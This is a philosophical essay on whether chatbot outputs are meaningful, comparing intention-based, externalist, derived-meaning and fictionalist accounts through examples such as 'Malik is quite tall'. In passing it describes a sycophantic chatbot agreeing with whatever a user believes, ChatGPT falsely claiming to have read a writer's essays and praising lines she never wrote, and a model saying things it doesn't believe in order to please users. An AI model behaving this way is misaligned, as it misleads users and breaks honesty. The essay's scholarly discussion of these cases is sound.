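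Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words are only sounds or marks, which could have meant anything, and that they get their meanings from conventions. These conventions are arbitrary and change over time, as the histories of "awful" and "bully" show. A language is useful for communication only if its speakers reliably interpret it the same way. They conclude that a speaker has to connect her words with one set of conventions rather than another, as with "boot", and that she does so through her intentions and beliefs.

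Most of this is hard to dispute, but it mainly concerns how a word gets a standing meaning in a community. English speakers' attitudes may be necessary for "boot" to mean anything, even if not everything that produces the word needs to have them. The argument does show that something must connect a particular string with English. In an example Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Putnam, an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". The trail has no meaning, and they think a chatbot's output is similar.

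The ant, though, lacks both intentions and any connection with English. Its trail would have looked the same if English had never existed, whereas a chatbot writes English sentences because it learned from English text. The example therefore can't show which of the two absences makes the trail meaningless.

### Implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the attitudes a speaker needs are implicit. This is their reply to the worry that it is far-fetched to require beliefs about conventions, since a child can talk about bats without having the concept of a convention. Someone can put an explicit belief into words, whereas an implicit belief is information stored in the structure of her mind that shows in her behaviour. Sita has two concepts that correspond to "bat", one of the mammal and one of the equipment, and her implicit beliefs about the word consist in this correspondence.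 She implicitly intends to talk about the mammal if a thought containing her concept of the mammal explains why she says "bat".

This makes intentions much less demanding, but it leaves open what makes one of Sita's concepts a concept of flying mammals. It can't be a further intention, because that intention would need content too, and so on without end. Perhaps it is her past encounters with bats, or the way she uses the concept in reasoning, or the best interpretation of her behaviour. But if facts like these can give content to a state of Sita's brain without an intention, we need a reason to think they couldn't do the same for a state of a model, or for a word.

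One possible reason is that Sita has seen bats and a text-only model hasn't. This is a reasonable answer, but it is close to Bender and Koller's argument, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish from their own. It also applies less well to a chatbot that takes images.

Sita's own comparison class isn't perfectly definite either. If a sentence were meaningful only when its speaker's intention selected exactly one proposition, her remark about Malik would be meaningless too.

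### The case against intentions in a model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with how a program splits text into tokens for a model. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. With English text, this tends to produce tokens such as "ee" and "ea" but not "aa", and many tokens are neither words nor meaningful parts of words. They conclude that the process loses information about which units have meanings.

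But anyone with the list of tokens can turn it back into the original text, so a model may be able to work out where the words are. People similarly have to infer where one word ends and the next begins when they listen to speech. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives the example of a stream of sound that could be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it".

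Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the cricket bat, and that the vector therefore can't determine which is meant. But only the vector that enters the first layer is the same in both cases. As with "tall", the later vectors for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

Stone and Stojnić explain how training produces such differences. Early in training, the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" differ only slightly and at random. Training pushes some of them in a direction that makes "tennis" and "serve" more probable nearby, and others in a direction that makes "din" and "banging" more probable. They cite studies of BERT, an early language model, as evidence that models distinguish fine-grained senses.

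A difference between vectors might still have no effect on what a model writes. Researchers can test this by changing a model's internal state and observing its output. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) describes such a test for adjectives such as "warm", which has different senses in "The welcome was warm" and "The soup was warm". The experimenters alter the state while the model explains what the adjective means, and another model classifies the explanation as literal or metaphorical. A similar experiment with "bat" could show whether a particular state leads a model to write about the animal. Such a state would resemble an implicit intention, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour.

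They would object that vectors can be interpreted in endlessly many ways, so even a vector that distinguishes the two senses needn't represent either sort of bat. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also learn from images, proteins or brain scans. They argue that nothing available to the transformer indicates whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish. But the firing pattern of Sita's neurons, considered by itself, doesn't show what it is about either. The blogger anotherpanacea makes the related point in *Denotation Without Answerability* that no part of an account of neurons contains an intention, yet people have intentions.

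They also argue that a model learns only to predict tokens, so it could at most have beliefs about which tokens go together. They contrast the model with Sita, who gives directions from Jackson Heights in Queens to New York University by remembering where the F train stops. This argument comes close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy, because the training objective doesn't settle whether a model represents the route.

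Random sampling is an even weaker reason to think that a model's statement is indeterminate. Sita may choose between several wordings, but they all express the same belief, whereas a model's possible continuations may contradict one another. This shows at most that the model had no settled message before it started writing. The sentence it ends up writing can still express one determinate proposition.

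Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, and they have better reasons. In training, a program called a reward model scores replies by how much human raters would probably prefer them. It scores texts, and it is not guaranteed to consistently score those that convey one proposition above those that convey another. For example, a user might ask which of two answers is right and add that he thinks it is P. A sycophantic chatbot could reply "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because training has made it more likely to say "Yes". The scores also reflect what raters like in general, not what the current user believes.

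These reasons count mainly against the kind of intention that the British philosopher Paul Grice described in 1957, in which a speaker aims to affect what her hearer thinks by getting him to recognize that aim. Implicit intentions require much less, so a model might have them without having the kind Grice described. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality people attribute to them. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that models lack implicit intentions.

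### Borrowing from the prompt

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's sentence "Malik is quite tall" has indeterminate content, but they concede an exception if the model is relying on something in the user's prompt. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old boy and the chatbot answers "Malik is quite tall", the question seems to supply the comparison class.

This concession matters because, on their view, the chatbot doesn't intend to adopt the user's comparison class, so something other than the producer's own intention has selected it. They could reply that the selection still depends on the user's intention. But that is a weaker claim than step 2, and many of a chatbot's statements could satisfy it. The user's intention also wouldn't select a particular Malik if the user asked only for a sentence about someone called Malik.

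### A language with the same text and other meanings

To show that a model's output doesn't depend on what its training text means, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, training on them would plausibly produce the same weights, and the model would give the same replies.

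A person who grew up there would differ from Sita in many ways. For example, if "blue" meant green in English*, that person would have learned to connect the word with the sight of green things. The argument therefore doesn't apply to words that people learn by looking.

It does apply to words that people learn only by reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads an unreliable web page that credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof. They accept that she refers to Peano when she repeats the claim. If the name on the page had belonged to someone else, she would have been talking about that person, even though her brain could have been in exactly the same state. Her word has a meaning although nothing inside her distinguishes the two cases.

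A photocopier also fails the test, because it would make the same marks from a page of English*. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means. They point out that a copier reproduces its text faithfully, while a model doesn't. The two machines do differ in this way, but the example of English* doesn't depend on that difference.

### Meaning without intentions

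Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a choice about which of three incompatible claims to reject. The claims are that chatbots' words are meaningful, that words are meaningful only if their producer has communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever keep the first claim by rejecting the third, attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to ChatGPT. Stone and Stojnić instead reject the second, and argue that it is false of people's words too.

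Slips of the tongue are the best evidence against the view that only a speaker's intentions can select the content. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". He loses the point because his sentence is false, although he never intended to say anything about rats. This is awkward for the account of implicit intentions, because the thought that led him to speak was about cats.

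In another example, Dr. X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6 p.m. He looks at his watch, which says 4 p.m., points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped an hour ago, so it is actually 5 p.m., and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. If the nurse gives Jane her medication at 7 p.m., she can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. If a sentence had no meaning unless it matched the speaker's intention, she would have followed no instruction.

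Defenders of intentions can answer that both men were at least trying to speak English. The examples show that a speaker needn't intend the particular word or referent he ends up with, but they don't show that something with no intentions can use words.

To close this gap, Stone and Stojnić offer an account of what makes something a word. When a person speaks, an unconscious process selects an entry from her mental store of words, and this selection determines which word she uses. The entry for the sporting "racket" goes back through other speakers to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the entry for the noise goes back to a Middle English imitation of the sound. They think a model's trained vectors do a similar job and go back to the same sources through the training text. On this account, a word has its conventional meaning whatever produced it, just as a chess program's moves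 are chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. The account also fits the judgment about Sita's bat, since she selected the word for the animal.

Stone and Stojnić explain pronouns by appealing to rules that rank the possible referents by prominence. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what two people did to Stanley. They also discuss an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". This sounds like a mistake about Reagan's sex, even if the speaker immediately explains that he meant Thatcher. If hearers simply looked for the most likely intention, they would easily understand "her" as Thatcher.

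This is good evidence that rules restrict what a pronoun can refer to, but the rules don't always leave only one reading. In the sentences about the glasses, "she" is probably Sita if the second sentence explains how Sita could see so far, and Maya if it describes what Sita saw. Stone and Stojnić treat such cases as ambiguous between two structures. Something still has to determine which structure the chatbot's text has. If it isn't an intention, it might be an internal state that distinguishes the two structures, as the later vectors distinguish the two rackets.

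The comparison class for "tall" is even less settled. Stone and Stojnić believe that linguistic rules also govern how people negotiate standards for vague words, but they acknowledge that such proposals need more support before anyone can apply them to chatbots. They make a good case that a chatbot's "tall" is the English word, but they don't identify a rule that would select five-year-old boys as the comparison class.

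*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's sentences can get their meaning and truth-values from its designers' intentions. This account works well for a recorded announcement at a railway station, but Stone and Stojnić object that nobody at a chatbot's developer decides what "that" should refer to in a particular reply. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton 2026) argues that disputes of this kind conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. Separating them is useful here because a sentence might be true even if the chatbot that wrote it didn't mean anything by it.

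### Reading as pretence

If chatbots' replies are meaningless, it is puzzling that people understand and learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by what they call ersatz meaning. A reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the reply and interprets it accordingly. If she asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot mentions bats, she takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and false. On their view, she has chosen the interpretation likely to teach her most, rather than discovered what the reply means.

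*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) had already developed a fuller account of this kind from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In a game of make-believe, a prop is an object that makes it appropriate to imagine certain things. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger whatever its grower intended. Mallory regards a chatbot's text as a prop and the chatbot as a fictional character. People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is.

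Much of Mallory's argument is against the view that people who talk to chatbots must be deluded. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and he took this as a sign of delusion, although she had watched him work on the program for months. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, but accepts that some users do mistake a chatbot for a person. The difference between pretence and belief may matter most for chatbots that imitate empathy, because critics fear that users will come to depend on them emotionally. Friend and Goffin discuss these chatbots in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*.

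It is less obvious that people pretend when they ask a chatbot for practical information. Stone and Stojnić mention the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a camp that could take his children on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. He needn't have imagined anybody writing the list. Mallory could answer that this pretence takes no effort, since on the same theory people make believe whenever they treat the marks on a calculator's screen as an answer. But if make-believe is that easy, it is hard to think what observation would show that a user wasn't pretending.

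The theories also disagree about whether a chatbot's statement can be true. Suppose a chatbot writes "The scarf is blue" about a green scarf. According to Stone and Stojnić, the sentence is literally false, whether or not the chatbot asserted it. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is false only on an interpretation that the reader supplies. According to Mallory, a person's report that "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri hasn't said anything, but a hearer can still learn from it when the film starts.

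Stone and Stojnić argue that critics of chatbots need chatbots' statements to have literal meaning. In one of their examples, ChatGPT claimed to have read a writer's essays and praised lines she had never written. Calling such claims false assumes that they mean something. A fictionalist can reply that they are false within the make-believe, which is enough to warn the writer not to rely on them. The example shows that people need to evaluate chatbots' claims, but not that those claims must have literal meaning.

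All three accounts allow people to gain knowledge from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that this is knowledge by testimony, since nobody has testified, and they leave open how people gain it. Mallory calls it quasi-testimony and compares it to learning from an instrument. A calculator is useful because its results are reliably correct, whereas a Ouija board can support a game of make-believe but its answers don't reliably match the facts. On Stone and Stojnić's account, a reader can take the words literally but still needs a reason to think they are true.

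If a user has told the chatbot that Malik is five and the chatbot writes "Malik is quite tall", readers will imagine a speaker who has his age in mind, and they will mostly agree about what "quite tall" conveys. Without that context, one reader may imagine a babysitter speaking and another a basketball coach, and on the pretence view neither has misunderstood the sentence.

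## Whether the community, the training text or the user can fix the content

Something outside a chatbot might give its sentences definite contents even if the chatbot has no intentions. Many philosophers think that people's words get much of their meaning from outside the speaker. Externalism is the view that meaning depends partly on such outside factors, including a word's causal history and the community that uses it. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1970s, and others have since applied it to language models. Those who apply it to models disagree about which outside facts matter, and some of these facts narrow down the content much more than others.

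### Belonging to a language community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, who, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's Lucy, knows of Peano only from a sentence that credits him with Gödel's proof. Luke still refers to Peano when he repeats the sentence, and could do so even if Peano's contemporaries had called him Georg Kreisel and he had acquired the name "Peano" only later. Luke refers to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

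Putnam told similar stories about words for kinds of things. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth used "water" for H₂O, because H₂O was what they drank and washed in. On an imaginary planet where a different liquid filled the lakes, people with the same beliefs would have used the same word for that liquid. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet "elm" means elm when they say it. They defer to experts, using the word for whatever kind of tree the experts use it for.

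If beliefs and experiences don't connect a word to the world, a model's lack of them needn't matter. Its training text consists of words that already have histories. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a model belongs to the community. They don't claim to settle it, but they count a chatbot's ability to converse normally as evidence of membership. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but they point out that language models are good at learning such connections between words.

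Intentions are a harder problem, because Luke at least implicitly intends to use "Peano" as other people do, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has any such intention. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, but they warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is a person and presumably has intentions, so his case can't show that reference is possible without them.

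If a chatbot belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to one man. Membership would also rule out the permuted interpretations that Quine's argument left open, because the history of the name "Tom" leads back to Tom, not Malik.

### Reference passed on in training

In Kripke's theory of names, someone gives a thing a name and other people pass it on in a chain, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark starts a new chain. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, asks whether a language model can belong to such a chain if it has no mental states. His example of how little a person needs to join one is Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist who says that Obama was not born in the United States. She can immediately use the name to ask who Obama is, although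 she has learned nothing true about him.

Koch answers that the chain needs some mechanism to keep the use of a name constant, but that this mechanism needn't be an intention. In a model, the mechanism is training, which makes the model use words as its training text does. A chatbot can also pick up a name from a user's message. Koch thinks that such a name keeps its reference only within that chat, because most chatbots don't add users' messages to their training data. So although the training text mentions many Maliks, if a user writes about her son Malik, the chatbot's "Malik" can refer to him until the chat ends.

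Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes Koch's claim that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models build vectors from statistics about words, which is probably not how children learn to talk. A text may also record someone apologizing, or describing the beach ball in front of him as red, and a model without regrets or senses can't do these things in the same way. These differences are real, but Koch could rely on the weaker claim that names in a model's output refer to the same things as they did in the training text. That doesn't require senses or regrets, since photocopying a text also preserves what its names refer to.

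Green prefers an argument that doesn't depend on how closely models resemble people. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun followed by a verb. His words would still mean that the dog barks, whereas dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would mean nothing. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. This argument has the advantage of covering words such as "not" and "quite", which nobody introduced by naming anything, but it establishes only a sentence's standing meaning.

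Jumbly Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from the work of Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who know the bearer of the name, from its consumers, who pick up the name from the producers. A model could be a consumer. For Millikan, a word means what it does because it served a function that led people to keep using it. The word keeps that function when a chatbot reproduces it, whatever the chatbot thinks. A chatbot differs from a parrot, which also reproduces words, because it uses them within a whole language. But Millikan's account doesn't settle where the boundary of "blue" lies. The word survives because it helps people pick out blue things, and it would have helped them just as much if blue had ended a shade earlier.

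### The main source of the information

Evans also had a theory of how names change their reference. In one of his examples, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later, a stranger arrives, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first they are still talking about the man who left, but as they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source of the information they associate with the name, and the name then refers to him. Dominance depends on how important the pieces of information are, not just on how many there are.

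Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this to an imaginary program, SmartCredit, which assesses loan applicants. If Lucie is the dominant source of the program's information, its verdict is about Lucie, even if some of that information is wrong. They add that what counts as dominant depends on the interests of the program's users. Suppose another program forecasts the American economy but gradually comes to rely mostly on Californian data. Whether its forecasts are now about California depends partly on whether its users care more about precise knowledge or general knowledge.

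Cappelen and Dever guide these choices by adapting Williamson's principle that interpretation should maximize the speaker's knowledge. They instead choose the theory of content that gives the interpreters the most knowledge, since people consult AI systems to learn things.

SmartCredit's verdict that Lucie is "high risk" makes this one of the few externalist accounts to deal with a degree expression. The programmers label past borrowers by whether they defaulted and train SmartCredit on them. If they mislabel three borrowers, SmartCredit's "high risk" might mean "high risk", or it might mean "high risk or one of those three". The method of scoring the program's answers matters too. Suppose it gives a 1% probability that a borrower is high risk, and he is. Lowering that probability to 0.1% would increase the penalty by less than 2% under one common scoring rule and by half under another, so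 programs trained with different rules will make different mistakes.

Cappelen and Dever imagine that bitcoin speculators are especially hard to assess. On one theory, "high risk" then means what it seems to mean, and on another it means "high risk or a bitcoin speculator". The first meaning gives the bank more useful knowledge if it refuses all speculators anyway, but otherwise the second may be more useful.

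If the bank's lending policy can affect what the program's output means, then the same output from the same program could mean different things for two banks. This is an uncomfortable result, but Cappelen and Dever accept that content depends on interests in this way. They also find it plausible that many questions about the content of AI outputs have no answer yet, and will get one only when people settle on a way of interpreting these systems.

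None of their rival contents concerns how likely a default must be for the risk to count as high. The labels record only who defaulted, so they don't determine that threshold. Cutoffs of 30% and 31% would probably give the bank about the same amount of knowledge. The principle can therefore exclude the three mislabelled borrowers from the meaning of "high risk" without selecting a threshold.

### Meaning copied from human text

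A photocopy of a book has derived meaning, because its words mean what they mean in the original. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a model's text could be meaningful in this way even though most of its sentences are new. They begin with n-gram models, much simpler programs that choose each word according to how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in the training text. If n is 1,000, the program mostly copies long passages, which mean what the originals mean. If n is 1, the program picks words at random, common ones more often. Each word is still a copy with derived meaning. But if the words form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence means nothing, because the words are in that order by accident.

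Something therefore has to join the words together. Suppose a program takes that sentence about Shakespeare and replaces his name with another one from its training text, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false and may never have been written before, but it is meaningful because the program has preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models preserve something more general, intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models write intelligible text because they were trained on intelligible text, and they would write gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish. This dependence and the histories of the individual words are together enough to give new sentences derived meaning.

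Inheritance from the training text doesn't explain how new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. ChatGPT wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If it does, it can't have inherited this reference from the training text, where nobody calls Robespierre by that name. They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intended to refer to him, which is some evidence that models have intentions. But they also have some sympathy for the view that most of a model's text is meaningful while its invented names are not.

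A few such details may not single out one man. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also mocked the monarchy in print, served on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the model had already represented Robespierre in some way before it invented the name Marion Starlight, the name would refer to him. If it hadn't, there may be no fact about which of the two men Marion Starlight is.

Derived meaning also works less well for "tall" than for "Shakespeare". A photocopied word has one original, whereas a model's "tall" derives from a vast number of earlier uses, some about toddlers and others about basketball players or buildings. These uses share the standing meaning of "tall", including its need for a comparison class, but they don't share a particular class that the new sentence could inherit.

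### Designers, users and readers

The intentions of the people who build a model, write to it or read its output might help fix what its words mean. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and its reading is still about that temperature because its maker intended each reading to give the temperature, whatever it was. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives designers a similar role in fixing what a model's words mean. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences, and that it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meanings. A defender could reply that if someone built an exact copy of a thermometer as an ornament, its reading might not be about the temperature either.

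Even if this reply succeeds, an intention that the model write English doesn't determine which comparison class applies to Malik. Designers could intend "tall" to be relative to whatever class the user has in mind, but then the user would determine the class.

Green suggests that users can often fix the content of a model's statement. For example, "The metal is not warm enough" has no definite content until it is clear whether people want to keep a plate of food warm or to work iron. Green doesn't expect models to settle this themselves, since that would require goals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that a user who asks whether Malik is tall for a boy of five seems to supply a comparison class for the reply.

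The words of the question may matter here, rather than the user's intention. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that feeds random prompts to a model and by chance produces the request for a renamed historical figure. They think the invented name would still refer to Robespierre, although nobody intended anything. One can doubt this and still accept the parallel point about Malik. If an automatic script asked whether Malik was tall for a boy of five and the chatbot replied "Yes, he's quite tall", the reply would mean that he is tall for a boy of five, even if nobody ever read the question. On this view, the text of the conversation fixes the comparison class, much as an earlier sentence can fix whom "she" refers to.

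When the conversation doesn't mention a class, only the reader could supply one. Lederman and Mahowald regard appeals to the reader as the most promising way to explain invented names without attributing intentions to models. But they fear that such appeals count too many things as meaningful. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the word "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the frog, but it wouldn't have said anything. A theory that assigns whatever content gives interpreters the most knowledge seems to imply that the frog had said something.

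On a more modest theory, the language community determines the words and their standing meanings, and the reader's interests determine only the comparison class. This avoids the objection about the frog, because frogs don't belong to the language community. Cappelen and Dever's principle would then limit which comparison class the reader can choose. If the chatbot's "quite tall" depends on the information that Malik is five, a reader who takes it to mean tall for his age acquires knowledge, while one who takes it to mean tall for a human being acquires a false belief. But if the chatbot has no information about a real Malik, nobody learns anything about him on either interpretation, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one.

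Readers can also have different interests. Suppose a parent buying trousers and a coach choosing players read the same reply. If each reader's interests fix the comparison class, the sentence has one content for the parent and another for the coach. Human speech doesn't normally work like this. When Sita says that Malik is tall, a coach who overhears her and takes her to mean tall for a basketball player has misunderstood her.

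### What deference can pass on

Most of these theories were designed for names and words such as "water" and "elm". Koch extends his argument from names to words for natural and social kinds, but not to every word. The history of a name or a natural-kind word leads back to something definite, such as one man or one chemical substance. For "elm", there are also experts who can tell elms from beeches.

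The history of "blue" leads back to skies, flowers, dyes and scarves of many shades, and no expert knows where blue ends. A physicist can measure the light that a scarf reflects, and a paint maker can decide that shade 50 is the last blue on her chart, but other people don't defer to either of them about the boundary. A chatbot that takes its word from the community therefore inherits all 21 candidate contents of "The scarf is blue" from the chart. Its "blue" can be as definite as ours, but not more. The community's use still rules out strange candidates, such as one on which the chatbot's "blue" means green.

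Deference to the community gives "quite tall" its standing meaning but not its comparison class, just as someone who learns the word "I" from Mary doesn't then use it to refer to Mary. A historian of mathematics can tell Luke who Peano was, but no expert on English can tell a chatbot's user which group "quite tall" compared Malik with. The community's usage makes some groups more likely than others, since people usually compare children with children of their own age, but speakers can depart from this tendency without misusing the phrase.

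### When two communities use a word differently

The standing meaning itself can be unsettled if the training text comes from communities that use a word differently. British speakers often use "quite tall" to mean fairly tall, while Americans often use it to mean very tall. Suppose a model has learned from large amounts of both kinds of text, and the comparison class is definitely five-year-old boys. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the threshold for "quite tall" could be any whole number of centimetres from 112 to 116 in British use, and any from 120 to 124 in American use. "He is quite tall" then has ten candidate contents.

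| Boy's height | British candidates that are true | American candidates that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 114 cm | 3 of 5 | None |
| 118 cm | All 5 | None |
| 122 cm | All 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 130 cm | All 5 | All 5 |

Malik, at 130 cm, is quite tall on all ten. A boy who is 118 cm tall is clearly quite tall by British standards and clearly not by American ones, so he isn't a borderline case for anybody. Mixing the two standards makes his case unsettled.

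Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many communities, which may make its words highly indeterminate. They add that people are in the same position on a smaller scale. Green similarly thinks that the name "Aristotle" is simply ambiguous, since in a model's training text it may refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A sentence about the doctrine of the four causes is about the philosopher, and one that mentions Jackie Onassis is probably about the magnate, but sometimes there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. "Quite" is harder to disambiguate, because both meanings suit the same sentences. The best clues are elsewhere in the conversation, such as the user writing "colour" or giving the boy's height in feet and inches.

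Counting uses wouldn't help, because a chatbot trained mostly on American text doesn't necessarily mean "very tall" when it calls a boy "quite tall" in a reply to a parent in Leeds. Cappelen and Dever's principle gives a better answer, which depends on how the model behaves. If it calls boys of 118 cm "quite tall" when writing to British users but not when writing to Americans, each group learns most by reading the words in its own way. If it follows American usage with everyone, the parent in Leeds would learn most by reading the reply as an American would, although she has no reason to suspect this. If it switches between the two usages without any pattern, she can't learn much from either reading.

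A woman who grew up in Leeds and has lived in Chicago for twenty years might use "quite tall" in two senses. She probably means very tall when she describes a boy to a neighbour in Chicago, and fairly tall when she describes him to her sister in Leeds. If she writes that he is quite tall under a photograph for relatives in both countries, she may not have thought about which she means. Her remark could then be as unsettled as the chatbot's, so the indeterminacy that comes from mixing communities isn't unique to models.

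But she has two advantages over a chatbot. She usually knows whom she is talking to, whereas a chatbot may have only a few lines of text to go on. She also saw the boy and formed an opinion about his height before choosing her words. If a cousin asks whether she meant fairly tall or very tall, she can often answer by reporting that opinion. A user can ask a chatbot the same question, but its answer reveals what the earlier sentence meant only if something had already fixed that meaning when the chatbot wrote it.

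## How a model's states differ from human beliefs

Like the woman from Leeds, Sita had an opinion about a boy's height before she spoke. She has seen Malik, and she acts on her opinion when she chooses his trousers. She will probably remember tomorrow what she thought today, and anyone who wonders which group she had in mind can ask her. These facts rule out some propositions her remark might have expressed, even if they leave the exact threshold open.

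A camera and a shopping tool would give a chatbot some of these connections, but other differences would remain. The chatbot draws its words at random, its answers can change with the wording of a question, and it holds many conversations at once. It can also play characters, and its developers may retrain it. Each of these facts might add candidate contents to its statements, remove a way to choose among them, or make no difference to what the statements express.

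### One model in many conversations

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. According to Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, current agents start each session without any memory of earlier ones, so they don't accumulate beliefs as people do. Some products make up for this a little by saving notes about a user and adding them to later prompts. Forgetting doesn't change what someone has already said. If a man with severe amnesia says that Malik is tall and forgets it within a minute, he still had some comparison group in mind. We have only lost evidence of which group he meant, which is a case of underdetermination. But on a theory like Lewis's, a speaker's later behaviour also helps to make one interpretation correct. A chatbot produces no more behaviour once its conversation has ended, so its lack of memory can remove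 something that would have made one interpretation correct rather than another.

Suppose the same model tells Malik's mother that Malik is tall and, in another conversation, tells a basketball coach that he isn't. If the model as a whole is the believer, it seems to contradict itself, and both comparison classes are candidates for both statements. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that a system merely stores. He suggests that in a neural network the active ones are in the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, and the stored ones are in the weights. Every conversation uses the same weights but has its own activations. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each session as a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today has no interest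 in the poetry that the model wrote yesterday. This works well for Malik, because the information that he is five exists only in his mother's conversation. The extra candidates appear only if the whole model, rather than the session, is treated as the believer.

Playing a character often makes the comparison class clearer. If a user asks the chatbot to answer as a basketball coach and it writes "Malik isn't tall", the comparison is presumably with players. The sentence may not express any belief of the model's, but that doesn't change what the sentence means, just as it wouldn't for an actor. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's changing answers might come from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say things it doesn't believe. Even so, a lie that Malik is tall has the same content as a sincere statement that he is. The content becomes less clear if the user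 later asks, in earnest, what size of trousers to buy Malik and the chatbot again writes "Malik isn't tall", because it may still be playing the coach. A human actor could say whether he had dropped the role, but the chatbot's answer might itself be part of the performance.

Later training doesn't affect what a model has already said, just as Sita's old remarks keep their content if she starts using "tall" differently. Developers can also keep the old weights and question the old version in the same state, which is impossible with a person. The philosopher Grace Helton raises a more serious worry. She argues that nobody has a belief that they can't change in response to strong evidence, and a model's weights stay the same while people use it, so it may seem unable to change its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation, even if they forget afterwards.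 For example, if the mother writes that Malik is actually nine, the chatbot may withdraw its statement, because 130 cm is roughly average at that age. This would also suggest that the chatbot had been comparing Malik with children his age, since his age would have been irrelevant to a comparison with human beings in general.

### Seventy answers of "tall" and thirty of "not tall"

Suppose a researcher opens 100 new conversations with a model and asks the same question in each: "A five-year-old boy is 116 cm tall. Is he tall for his age?" The model answers "tall" 70 times and "not tall" 30 times. (These figures are invented. If the model's probability of answering "tall" is 0.7, about 95% of such experiments will give between 61 and 79 answers of "tall".)

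On one reading, the model has a confidence of 0.7 in a single proposition, that the boy is tall. Since the question gives the boy's height, the model can be uncertain only about where "tall" begins. This reading therefore makes sense only if there is a hidden threshold, as epistemicists believe, or if the model is estimating what most English speakers would say.

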